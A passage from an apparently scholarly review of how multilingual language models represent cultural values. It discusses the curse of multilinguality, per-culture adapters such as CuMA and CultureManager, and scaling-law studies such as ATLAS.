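According to the theorem, the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so each doubling of the languages adds roughly the same number of dimensions.

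The proof builds such a space. It takes a concept's coordinates, *z*, and appends a code for the language, *u*. If every *z* has length 1 and every *u* has length *r*, the similarity between concept *c* in language *l* and concept *d* in language *m* is

(*z*_c · *z*_d + *u*_l · *u*_m) / (1 + *r*²).

Within one language the second product is always *r*², so the code doesn't change the ranking of concepts. If the codes are close enough together, a word's translations are also closer to each other than to words for other concepts. The codes must stay a minimum angle apart, but the number that can fit on a sphere at that spacing grows exponentially with its dimensions. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly the number in the world. Any design needs dimensions that grow at least logarithmically with the number of languages, because the translations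 of a single word already need a separate point for each language.

Trained models still fall short of this ideal. The researchers trained small models on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups, which differed in the total amount of text, how it was divided among languages, and which languages were tested. In four set-ups, adding languages worsened both the similarity rankings and the match between translations. The other four generally kept plenty of text for the tested languages, which suggests that the decline came from a shortage of data or computing power rather than of dimensions.

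The theorem gives weaker support for this view when applied to values. Its first condition gives all languages the same relations between concepts, but cultures can disagree about those relations. If A's writers associate obedience with weakness and B's associate it with virtue, a space that satisfies the condition cannot represent the difference. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that language-specific concepts and relations would need extra dimensions. The theorem also doesn't cover storing facts. Recording survey answers for twice as many countries takes about twice as many bits, although the total is small for national averages.

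### Answers by default

A model can hold a culture's norms but often fail to express them unless the prompt names the country. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,261 everyday scenarios based on documented norms in 75 countries, such as whether a host should open a present right away. They asked three models of 8 to 27 billion parameters for advice. When the prompt didn't name a country, 40% to 52% of the responses matched the local norm. Naming the country raised this to between 58% and 75%.

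When no country was named, the models scored 22 to 26 points higher on norms from five English-speaking countries than on norms from the rest. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Inside all three models, naming the United States changed the activations less than naming any other country did, which suggests it was already their default. But *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) found that metaphors written without a cultural cue leaned towards American ones for some concepts, such as time and freedom, and not for others, such as family.

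The models also did better when choosing between two behaviours than when recommending one unprompted. They chose correctly 76% to 87% of the time when the country was named. Multiple-choice tests, including most of those above, may therefore overstate how well a model applies what it has learned. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) similarly found that models reproduced a country's gender patterns when asked about them but favoured men when writing in local languages.

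A model's defaults matter because users seldom say what culture they come from. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions such as what the legal drinking age is, without naming a place. In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with the 26% expected from countries that share it. Most often the models added the American answer to a correct local one. They replaced the local answer in only 6.5% of responses, so the local fact was often available.

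A conversation may still contain hints about where the user lives. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) put clues such as a local shop or phone number into conversations, then asked models for a temperature, distance or price. The best models identified the country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but they often answered in the wrong units. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering mostly fixed this in the larger ones. Units are easier to get right than values, because a country has official units but no official position on many moral questions, such as whether divorce is acceptable.

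Context can also mislead a model. When Arif and colleagues named the country but added a false statement about its norms, the share of advice that matched the real norms fell to between 16% and 43%. When they blocked the false statement from influencing later stages of processing, Llama's share rose from 18% to 58%, almost exactly the rate without the false statement. The model still had the right norm, but the prompt had overridden it. Further training on examples with false norms raised the rate to at least 85%, even for countries absent from that training.

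A more basic difficulty is that a country's name doesn't identify who wrote a text. Outsiders also write about B, and a model learns from their descriptions. Suppose half the training text naming B comes from B's own writers, 80% of whom answer yes, and half from outsiders who portray B as 95% yes. A model that minimised its training loss perfectly would then answer yes 87.5% of the time when a prompt names B, overstating the 80% among B's own writers. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) concludes from European survey data that naming a country in a prompt produces a single assumption about it instead of its people's varied attitudes.

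Labels that record a text's origin could help a model separate what a culture's own writers think from what others write about that culture. In the experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, the web address alone provided most of the benefit, and adding the country and continent changed little. But when the researchers left a continent's text out of training, the model became worse at predicting that continent's news, whatever labels it received.

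## The view that cultures need separate model components

Labels can show a model where a text came from, but every culture's text still changes the same parameters. Some researchers think conflicting norms need separate components, with some way of choosing between them for each question.

One argument for separate components is that B's text would not have to compete with other cultures' text during training. At a mixture weight of 0.1%, learning B's answer reduced a shared model's average loss by only 0.0012 bits per question. For a component trained only on B's text, answering with the blend would raise the loss by 1.20 bits on every question. B's small share of the web would still limit the number of training examples, but it would not reduce the weight of each one.

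The other argument concerns interference, a loss of performance on one culture caused by training on another. Each training example pushes the parameters in the direction that lowers its own loss. If A's examples push a parameter up and B's push it down, the changes partly cancel. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CuMA*, argue that this produces "mean collapse", in which a model settles on an average that represents nobody. Their proof treats each culture's answers as a bell curve and the model as a single bell curve that must cover them all. If two cultures have centres μ₁ and μ₂ and shares π₁ and π₂, the best single curve has its centre at

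π₁μ₁ + π₂μ₂.

If the shares are equal and the centres are δ standard deviations apart, answers at this midpoint are about 2 exp(−δ²/8) times as common as answers at either centre, or about 2% as common when δ is 6.

The mathematics is sound, but a language model, unlike a single bell curve, can give high probabilities to two very different answers and change those probabilities when a prompt names a culture. In the proof, the collapse disappears when the model can use each person's profile, and a shared model can do that too if the profile is in the prompt. Only experiments can show whether interference is a serious obstacle in practice.

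### Small adapters on a frozen model

The cheapest way to separate cultures is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model consists largely of matrices, grids of numbers that multiply its activations. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices, *U* and *V*, so that activations *h* become

*Wh* + *UVh*.

Training changes only *U* and *V*, which together form an adapter. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 64, where *U* has 64 columns and *V* has 64 rows, contains about 0.5 million, or 3% as many.

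A developer can train one adapter per culture and load the matching one when the target culture is known, as *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) does. Training a Turkish adapter then can't damage a Korean one. The paper warns that an adapter may overfit when it has few examples, which is most likely for the smallest cultures.

CuMA doesn't assign adapters to cultures in advance. It trains eight adapters together with a router, a small network that picks two of them for each token. The router receives the token's activations and a numerical summary of the person's profile, which includes age, country and religion. Sun and colleagues tested how often Llama-3.1-8B could predict individuals' answers to World Values Survey questions:

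| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 32.4% |
| Original model told to answer as someone with that profile | 37.1% |
| One shared adapter | 34.3% |
| All parameters retrained | 45.3% |
| Several adapters, chosen from the text alone | 46.5% |
| CuMA | 50.5% |

In CuMA, different groups shared only 18% of their adapters on value questions, compared with 76% on mathematics problems. CuMA therefore shared more adapters on questions where people agree than on questions where they differ.

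The comparison with a shared adapter is less convincing because that adapter did worse than a prompt with no training, which suggests poor training settings more than a limit on what a shared adapter can do. A better test kept the eight adapters but hid the profile from the router. This lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 50.6% to 47.1%, so choosing adapters by who is asking improved accuracy.

### Expert models for groups of languages

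Separation can go further by giving each group of languages its own model. In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024) started from XGLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter multilingual model. They grouped 16 languages by linguistic similarity and trained a separate copy of XGLM on each group's text. To process Turkish, the system uses the copy trained on the group that includes Turkish. In another version, the researchers sorted documents by vocabulary and averaged the copies' predictions, giving more weight to copies whose training text resembled the prompt.

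They compared these experts with a single copy of XGLM trained on all 16 languages with the same computing budget. Eight experts trained on two languages each had lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) than the single model in every language, and the average fell from 12.68 to 11.77. But 16 single-language experts did worse than the eight pairs in every language except Swahili, which the grouping had paired with Vietnamese, a distantly related language. Training each language separately lost the benefit of positive transfer, where training on one language improves performance on another.

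Separate experts also made new languages easier to add. The researchers copied the Turkish expert and trained the copy on Turkish and Azerbaijani, which gave a perplexity of 32.7 on Azerbaijani (lower is better). A shared model that learned four new languages together reached 65.7. It also got worse at its older languages, whereas adding an expert left the existing experts unchanged.

Later work has put the experts inside one model. In this design, called a mixture of experts, the experts are alternative blocks in a layer, and a router sends each token to one of them. *Group then Scale* (2025) assigns experts to groups of similar languages, but each added language increases the computation needed to form the groups. In the models that Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained for *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, the router learned on its own how to divide tokens among the experts.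 Expanding from 12 to 200 languages raised the loss on the original 12 by 0.080 in models without separate experts, but by only 0.014 in models with 32 experts. Extra experts also add parameters, so greater capacity may explain the improvement just as well as separation does.

Dag and colleagues also expanded a 32-expert model from 50 to 200 languages, with enough extra computation to restore the average loss on the original 50. The model still did worse on 32 of those 50 languages, so a good average can hide declines for most of the groups it covers. These results concern language skill, not values.

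The AI company Cohere has also released regional versions of *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026), a model with 3.35 billion parameters that covers 70 languages. Regional training helped with local languages but could weaken safety and instruction-following, so Cohere merged each regional version with the global one.

### A main model that consults community models

Adapters and experts require access to a model's parameters, which many companies don't allow. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, left the main model unchanged and had it consult smaller ones. They trained six copies of Mistral-7B, an open model, on news and social media from the political left, centre and right. Each copy comments on the user's question, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways:

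- For Overton pluralism, it summarises all the comments in one response.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested group and bases its answer on that.
- For distributional pluralism, it produces a separate set of answer probabilities after reading each comment, and the system averages them using weights such as each community's share of the population.

In the two-culture example, this averaging would return 26%, the same as a blending model, but here the developer can see and change the weights.

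On international opinion surveys, the system reduced the distance between models' answers and people's by 15% on average. The reduction was 26% for the United States but 9% for Nigeria, probably because the community models were trained mostly on American sources. Adding a model trained on texts about African cultures reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7%, without worsening the answers for unrelated communities.

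The main model still controls what reaches the user. Its responses reflected only 51% of the community models' comments, and about a third of its sentences contained nothing from those comments. A community model could therefore represent a minority's norm perfectly without affecting the answer.

### CultureManager and the evidence for interference

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, present the most direct recent argument for one adapter per culture. Their system, CultureManager, works in five steps:

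1. GPT-4o reads a few unlabelled examples of a task, such as detecting hate speech, and writes web searches about the task and the culture.
2. A search program finds relevant pages and summarises them.
3. GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled examples in the task's format, about 1,000 per culture.
4. The researchers train a separate LoRA adapter on each culture's examples.
5. When a new text arrives, a prompt asks the original model which listed culture fits it best. The system loads that culture's adapter, or none if the answer is "Others".

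The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and two tasks for each of five cultures. The researchers compared CultureManager with two kinds of training on World Values Survey data. "Plain" training used 50 survey questions, while "augmented" training used an earlier method, CultureLLM, to generate many more examples from them. They tried each kind on one culture alone and on all five together. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over each culture's two tasks. F1 combines the share of the model's flags that were correct with the share of texts it should have flagged that it did flag, and 100 is perfect.

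| Culture and tasks | Original | Plain, one culture | Plain, pooled | Augmented, one culture | Augmented, pooled | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic: hate speech, offensive language | 30.97 | 42.95 | 37.59 | 49.73 | 56.64 | 57.18 |
| Bengali: racism, threats | 48.18 | 49.16 | 48.32 | 46.30 | 49.33 | 51.53 |
| Chinese: gender bias, spam | 29.96 | 23.04 | 23.62 | 31.78 | 36.44 | 49.57 |
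| Spanish: negative stance, stereotypes | 48.39 | 49.79 | 45.44 | 53.39 | 50.62 | 54.71 |
| Turkish: abuse, spam | 44.14 | 52.61 | 44.48 | 58.52 | 57.88 | 61.69 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that cultures interfere with one another, and the results from unaugmented survey data mostly support this. Pooling the cultures' data lowered the score for four of the five cultures and lowered the five-culture average by 3.6 points. With augmented data, however, pooling raised the score for three cultures and raised the average by 2.2 points. On a separate test of knowledge of five countries' customs, pooling helped in five of ten comparisons and hurt in the other five.

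Some of these differences may be chance. When the researchers repeated the pooled, augmented training five times, the score for Arabic hate speech had a standard deviation of 14 points, larger than its apparent gain of 9. Some of the losses with plain survey data are harder to attribute to chance. Pooling lowered the Turkish abuse score from 63.0 to 48.3, with standard deviations of only 1.9 and 3.2. Interference can therefore be real, but training on several cultures doesn't inevitably cause it.

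CultureManager's scores don't isolate the benefit of separate adapters either, because it also trains on different data. When Zhang and colleagues trained one adapter on all its synthetic examples, performance fell by more than it had in the survey comparisons. But each culture had its own tasks, so pooling the cultures also mixed abuse detection with spam detection and gender bias tasks. The researchers think the variety of task formats made the interference worse.

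Several of the tasks also reveal little about values. Recognising spam, unlike judging whether a message is offensive, depends little on social norms. Yet spam detection accounted for nearly all of CultureManager's 13-point lead in Chinese over training on pooled, augmented data, while the two methods' gender-bias scores were almost identical (35.6 and 35.5). On Arabic offensive language, the original model scored 76.2 with only a prompt describing the culture, compared with CultureManager's 69.4, so it already had much of the knowledge it needed. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, CultureManager raised the Arabic average only from 65.1 to 67.6, but the Bengali average rose from 33.0 to 50.7.

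A single adapter can also learn to respond to cultural cues. *CoCoA* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters to prefer local items when the prompt mentions a culture, such as the Korean drink sikhye over espresso, and to favour neither when it doesn't. The share of comparisons in which models ranked the foreign item higher fell from 43% to 24% when the prompt had a cue, and preferences stayed balanced when it didn't. Removing a procedure meant to stop the two goals' training updates from cancelling made almost no difference. But the conflict was between prompts with and without a cue, and the items were foods, names and places, so opposing moral views might interfere more.

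### What separation costs

Separate components still depend on cues to the writer's culture, and a router can make weak cues more harmful. In the earlier example, 60% of the texts containing an expression typical of B came from A. A router that always picks the likelier culture would send all these texts to A's adapter, so B's writers would get A's values even if B's adapter were perfect. Averaging the adapters' answers, weighted by the probability of each culture, would reduce the error but give up strict separation.

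CultureManager's router was over 95% accurate on most tasks but less accurate on spam. Its main test was fairly easy because the five cultures wrote in different languages. Telling a Mexican user from a Spanish one would be harder, and a single "Arabic" adapter groups everyone from Morocco to Oman into one culture. CuMA's detailed profiles avoid some of these problems, but users may not want to disclose their religion or ethnicity. CuMA's extra processing also adds delay. A small version took 125 milliseconds to produce the first token, compared with 46 for an ordinary adapter.

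People who belong to several cultures fit poorly into any fixed list of cultures. A router that picks one adapter must treat a Turkish German as either Turkish or German. Averaging the two adapters wouldn't necessarily describe Turkish Germans, who may have norms of their own. Zhang and colleagues didn't test tasks that involve several cultures at once, such as translation. *CALM* (2026) avoids fixed categories by treating culture as a changing state inside one model. It estimates a cultural identity from the input, drafts an answer, and revises the draft if the draft implies a different identity.

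A small culture also has little text for training its own component. Synthetic examples can fill the gap, but they may contain an outsider's view of the culture. One of CultureManager's German examples labels as true the claim that workplaces follow rules strictly, which is close to a stereotype. Nobody checked the examples individually. Sharing a component with a related culture would provide more real text, but might lose the differences that separation was meant to protect.

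Separating cultures does little to represent people who disagree with most of their own culture. Even a perfect component for B leaves out the fifth of its people who dissent if it always gives the most likely answer. A model of a divided group should spread its probability across several answers, yet Sun and colleagues count CuMA's more decisive answers as evidence against mean collapse. Better evidence is that CuMA's answer probabilities were closer to people's actual answers than those of the other methods they tested. Splitting each culture further, for example by religion or generation, would capture some of the disagreement but leave each component with even less text to learn from.

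## How much languages compete inside one model

Separate components are worth adding only if a shared model lacks the capacity to represent every culture. Researchers have studied competition for capacity more closely among languages than among cultures, because they can measure how well a model predicts any language they have text in. A language also takes far more capacity than a set of survey averages, since the model has to learn its vocabulary and grammar. If adding dozens of languages barely worsens a model's predictions in the ones it already had, a lack of capacity probably isn't what dilutes a culture's values, though something else could.

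### The curse in small models

The name "curse of multilinguality" comes from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, in which Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages. They tested each model on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved the results, especially for languages with little text. Adding more languages after that made the results worse for every language. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

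Adding capacity by making the layers 25% wider let a model trained on 30 languages match one trained on 7, but making them 50% wider was not enough for 100 languages. Conneau and colleagues blame the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that a model can read and write, because all 100 languages had to share 150,000 tokens. In another test, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and shrank the rest of the model to keep its total size constant. Accuracy rose by 2.8%, so part of the accuracy lost by adding languages came from how the parameters were divided between the vocabulary and the rest of the model.

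Sharing a model with another language can hurt even a language with little text, though researchers at first thought it hurt only languages with plenty. *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov, 2020) compared two models for each of six languages, one trained on that language alone and one trained on it together with English. Telugu had only 0.3 million sentences of training text, yet on a test of finding names in Telugu text, the Telugu model scored 82.1 and the Telugu-English model 76.2. Swahili, which had even less text, was the only language that benefited from English across the tests.

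Swahili gained from sharing a model with English because the model trained on Swahili alone began to overfit. The researchers reproduced this effect by cutting French and Russian to 100,000 sentences each, after which both did better when trained with English than when trained alone. The cut barely changed how well the shared models handled English, so the amount of competing text did not determine the harm to English.

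Wang and colleagues also tried giving each language some layers of its own. In one version, this removed most of the interference, raising the average score for picking out names from 84.7 to 86.5, close to the 86.9 of the single-language models. But it also removed most of the positive transfer between languages. When they taught the model the task in English and tested it in the other language, the separate layers lowered its score from 57.4 to 13.8.

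In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 small models across 252 languages to measure how text from other languages helps or hurts performance. They added text from ten other languages to a language's own text, then estimated how much of its own text alone would have given the same performance. For a language with 1 million tokens, the best additions improved performance as much as 33% more of its own text if the other languages were similar, and 22% more if they were not. For a language with 1 billion tokens, adding a billion tokens of other languages hurt performance as much as removing 63% of its own text, or 88% in the smallest models.

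Each language kept all its own text in these experiments, so the harm to large languages can't come from training on less of it. The harm was smaller in larger models, which suggests that limited capacity causes it. But the largest model had about 45 million parameters, and a modern model can have thousands of times as many.

### The cost of adding languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried the question to models of up to 8 billion parameters. They ran 774 training experiments on text from more than 400 languages. About 120 of the runs measured the curse directly, using mixtures of 4 to 50 languages in equal shares. The researchers found that the loss on any one language roughly follows

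*L* = *L*∞ + *AK*^φ / *N*^α + *BK*^ψ / *D*^β,

where *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens in that one language. *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and *A*, *B*, α and β are positive constants. The middle term is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the last is the loss that comes from limited text. With one language, the formula reduces to a standard one for predicting how loss falls as models and their training data grow.

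The exponents on *K* measure how each term changes with the number of languages. The fitted value of φ is 0.11, so quadrupling the number of languages multiplies the size term by 4^0.11, or about 1.16. This term grows because more languages share the model's capacity. The fitted value of ψ is −0.04, so the same change multiplies the text term by 4^−0.04, or about 0.95. This term shrinks because of positive transfer, in which text in other languages partly makes up for text the model lacks in a given language.

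Suppose a developer wants to serve four times as many languages without making the model worse in any of them. The way to do this with the least compute is to bring each term back to its old value, which means multiplying the parameters by 4^(φ/α) and the text per language by 4^(ψ/β). Longpre and colleagues calculate that this takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens. Each language then has 32% less text than before, and positive transfer makes up the difference. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows by a factor of 3.84, slightly less than the fourfold increase in languages.

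A model needs to be only 40% larger to handle four times as many languages, so the curse of multilinguality is mild. This is consistent with the proof by Bafna and colleagues that the embedding space needs to grow only logarithmically as languages are added. It also suggests that the languages share much of what the model learns, since storing each one separately would take about four times the capacity.

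The same formula helps explain why experiments on the curse disagree. The figures in the example imply that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15. If the developer adds the languages but keeps the model's size and the total amount of text fixed, each language keeps only a quarter of its text, and both terms grow by about 16%. If each language keeps all its text, the size term still grows by 16%, but the text term shrinks by 5%. If the model started with the most efficient balance of size and text, its text term is about three times as large as its size term, so the 5% decrease nearly cancels the 16% increase.

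Extra languages do harm in a small model with abundant text, where the size term dominates, but help when a language has little text and the text term dominates. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern. The exponents are rounded, so the near-cancellation is only approximate. The formula also ignores the declining value of repeated text, which matters for languages with little text. The collection used for *ATLAS* has 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 770 million of Swahili, so a long training run with equal shares would have to repeat the Swahili text many times.

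### Which languages help which

The formula treats all languages alike, but some are much better partners than others. To compare them, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on equal amounts of two languages, a source and a target. They counted the tokens each model needed to reach the loss on the target language that a single-language model had reached after 42 billion tokens. The transfer score is

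2 − (tokens needed by the two-language model) / (42 billion).

A model that needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, scores 0 because the source language neither helped nor hurt its learning of the target language. A positive score means the source language helped, and a negative score means it interfered.

Most pairs of languages interfered with each other. Pairs that share a script, such as the Latin alphabet, averaged −0.23, while pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. By the definition above, those averages correspond to about 94 billion and 100 billion tokens. Closely related languages scored higher, and Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. Larger models reduced the interference between poorly matched languages, but longer training barely changed which pairs interfered.

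The benefits often ran in one direction. Across all pairs, the correlation between how much one language helped another and how much it got back was −0.11, close to zero. English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 languages but gained less from them. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but pairs with different scripts and origins, such as Chinese and Persian, often benefited unequally. A minority language may therefore gain from sharing a model with a larger language even if the larger language gains nothing.

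Urdu and Pashto are the worrying cases, with clearly negative scores when paired with every other language in the comparison. But those scores are estimates. The full matrix covers 1,444 pairs of languages, and the researchers measured only about 80 of them, all among ten widely used languages that include neither Urdu nor Pashto. To estimate the rest, they took a model already trained on 420 languages, trained it further on one language at a time, and recorded what happened to the others. They then used a statistical model to convert these changes into transfer scores. It accounted for 85% of the variation in tests on the measured pairs, but nobody tested it on pairs involving languages as small as Pashto. Script may explain part of Urdu's low scores, since Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script while its close relative Hindi uses Devanagari.

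Longpre and colleagues suspect that script matters because languages with the same script can share tokens. Chang and colleagues found that grammar plays a larger role. In their small models, similarity in sentence structure explained 24% of the variation in how much a language gained, and adding geography and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26%. Both explanations concern the form of a language, and similar form, such as the alphabet Turkish and Vietnamese share, is no reason to expect speakers to hold similar values on subjects like divorce.

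The choice of partners also improved predictions of the loss. The adaptive transfer scaling law, which gives *ATLAS* its name, replaces the amount of text in a language with an effective amount:

own text + Σ τᵢ × (text in partner language *i*) + τ × (all other text).

Each τ is a fitted weight for how useful that text is, and repeated text counts for less. On language mixtures left out of the fitting, this law explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 66% for a version that lumped all the other languages together.

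Even though languages often interfere with each other, a model for a language with little text usually does better if it starts from a shared model. Longpre and colleagues compared training a model on one language from scratch with continuing to train the 420-language model on that language. The model trained from scratch did better only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Their collection has 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi, so a Hindi model would have to train on all of it at least 18 times to reach 144 billion.

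### Adding English, then adding hundreds of languages

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues had a more optimistic result, finding no significant curse of multilinguality in models they trained with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters (*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, 2025).

Their first experiment tested whether training on more English makes a model worse at 29 other languages. In one version, every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less text in the other languages. The average loss on those languages stayed fairly stable until English made up about 40% of the text, then rose once it reached half. In the other version, the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top. Even with 135 billion tokens of English, or 60% of the text, the models did no worse on the other languages.

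The second version is strong evidence against the idea that a majority's text pushes out everyone else's. A model with 1.1 billion parameters was trained on one and a half times as much English as all other text combined, without measurable harm to the other languages. But the model it was compared with, which had no English, was also trained on 29 languages, so any harm from sharing a model among those 29 was already present in the baseline. Chang and colleagues instead used a separate model for each language as the baseline.

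Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether introducing languages gradually would reduce interference. They trained some models on English alone, or on a few large languages, before adding the rest. Each time they added languages, the loss on the earlier ones rose for a while and then came back down. By the end of training, the order made almost no difference for languages other than English. English did slightly better in some of these runs, but only because those models had trained on more English text.

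The second experiment increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400 in a model with 3 billion parameters. Every run used 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English. The other languages kept their natural distribution, meaning that their shares matched the amount of text available. The loss on English hardly moved:

| Languages besides English | Loss on English | Tokens in the 25 largest | Tokens in all the others |
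|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 60.1 billion | 0 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 55.8 billion | 4.3 billion |
| 100 | 2.682 | 55.1 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 200 | 2.680 | 55.0 billion | 5.1 billion |
| 400 | 2.678 | 55.0 billion | 5.1 billion |

English scores on benchmarks of skills such as reading comprehension and everyday reasoning also stayed at about 50%. Average loss on the other large languages was stable too.

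The last two columns explain much of this. Moving from 25 languages to 400 removed only about 5 billion tokens from the 25 largest. The final 200 languages had around 10 million tokens between them, or roughly 50,000 each, less text than a typical novel. The experiment therefore shows that a model can include hundreds of rare languages without harming the common ones, but it gives little reason to think that the model learned the rare ones.

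### What each experiment holds fixed

Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share of the training data. Their comparison of model sizes used 25 billion tokens in total, so each language had 6.25 billion tokens in a mixture of 4 languages and 0.5 billion in a mixture of 50. In this setup, the loss on each language rose as others were added. Foroutan and colleagues instead held English at 40 billion tokens, and the natural distribution protected the other large languages almost as well. For English, very little changed between 25 languages and 400.

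Both results can therefore be right. Adding languages does the most harm when it takes text away from the existing ones, and little when the new languages bring almost no text. When Foroutan and colleagues raised the share of small languages instead, the loss on English rose slightly. They conclude that the number of languages matters less than the model's finite capacity and the quality and distribution of its training text.

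This leaves open whether languages compete when none of them loses any text. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested this with models that read text as images, keeping each language's amount of text and computing power the same as others joined. Scores for the four original languages still fell on all five sets of tests. A larger model more than recovered the losses and had the best results on every set. Because these models have no list of tokens, an overcrowded vocabulary can't be the cause. Adding languages in a shared script did as much harm as adding new scripts, which fits the suspicion that script matters in ordinary models because of shared tokens.

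Languages therefore do compete for capacity, but in these studies a larger model reduces or removes the competition. The models that Foroutan and colleagues trained are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. National survey averages take so little space to store that the commercial models are more likely to be limited by a lack of text about how societies differ than by a lack of capacity.

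### Penalties on particular tasks

Average loss can hide weaknesses in specific skills, and two studies from 2026 found penalties for multilingual models on narrow tasks. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (Trott and Rivière, 2026) examines words with more than one meaning, such as "lamb", which is meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". People had rated how related the two uses of each word were, and Trott and Rivière checked how well distances between a model's internal representations predicted those ratings.

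One study compared 20 models trained on only English or only Spanish with four multilingual models. After adjusting for model size, layer and language, the multilingual models explained about 16 percentage points less of the variation in people's ratings. They also split words into more tokens, packed their representations into a narrower range of directions and, in Spanish, gave less attention to the word that settles the meaning. Together, these differences statistically accounted for the whole gap.

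The task resembles the cultural problem in that one nearby word can change the right interpretation, much as a country's name can change the right answer to a question about values. But the evidence for a cause is weak. Models with more attention to the clarifying word tended to perform worse, while Trott and Rivière had expected the opposite. They describe their findings as correlational, and they had to use older kinds of models that read a sentence in both directions.

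The other task was text normalisation, which turns informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) trained a tiny model with 1.49 million parameters on between 1 and 12 sets of text, most of them in a single language. A score of 1 means the model fixed everything, and 0 means it did no better than leaving the text unchanged. Averaged over ten of the sets, the score was 0.312 when the model was trained on each set alone, peaked at 0.316 with two languages and fell to 0.191 with all twelve sets, about 40% below the peak. When Rahbar kept the total amount of text constant, the score fell by about 52%.

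Dutch fell furthest, from 0.464 alone to 0.164 with all twelve, and English fell almost as far, from 0.384 to 0.088. For Spanish and Italian, which the averages leave out, the model damaged more words than it fixed no matter how many languages it trained on, but it did worst when it trained on either one alone. These two had the fewest examples of words that needed changing, about 550 and 920, so the other languages' examples probably helped them more than competition for capacity hurt them, even in this tiny model.

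The 40% fall may overstate the competition for capacity. Training stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, which is enough for about seven passes through the combined text but more than a hundred through the Danish text alone. Each language could therefore get less training as others were added, even though none of its text was removed. Rahbar acknowledges that the design can't separate this effect from interference or a lack of parameters, and limits the conclusion to compact models.

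### What loss cannot show about values

A model can nearly always identify the language of a text from its words. Cultures that share a language are harder to tell apart, so a model could keep 50 languages separate and still blend the norms of Chile and Spain.

Even within a single language, average loss is a poor measure of whether a model keeps norms distinct. In the two-culture example, with 10% of the text from B, blending adds 0.92 bits of loss to each question about B, or 0.64 in the natural-log units used for figures such as 2.68. If one token in every thousand of B's text depended on a norm like this, blending all those norms would raise the average loss on B's text by only 0.00064. The loss on English varied by about six times as much, 0.004, across the five runs above, while English benchmark scores showed no clear trend.

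Positive transfer could easily hide the damage from blending. A's text might teach the model grammar, facts and writing styles that also appear in B's. If B's average loss started at 2.68, a 1% improvement would lower it by about 0.027, roughly 40 times the increase from blending. A developer who watched only the loss would see the model getting better at B's language, even if its most likely answer to a question about B had changed from yes to no.

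## Whether language ability brings local values with it

A model can learn Danish and Dutch without contradiction. "Dog" is *hund* in Danish and *hond* in Dutch, and the surrounding words nearly always show which one fits. Norms are harder to keep apart because two societies can give opposite answers to the same question, and the question may not show which society's answer applies.

Fluency could bring local values with it if a prompt's language reliably indicated the writer's society. Danish is a good indicator, since most people who write it live in Denmark, but Spanish is a poor indicator that a writer is from Chile. Translated text makes language even less reliable. In the two-culture example, if translations of A's writers made up 60% of the text in B's language, the model's most likely answer in that language would be A's "no".

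Most of the evidence comes from finished models, which differ in many ways besides the languages they know, so it can show whether language ability and local values tend to go together, but not why.

### The first tests

*Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) tested three multilingual models that fill gaps in sentences rather than hold conversations. One was XLM-R, which was introduced in the study that named the curse of multilinguality. The researchers turned survey questions into sentences with a missing word. In one, for example, the word could be "important" or "unimportant", describing having enough time for home life. They machine-translated the sentences into 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country or region, and compared the probabilities the models gave the two words.

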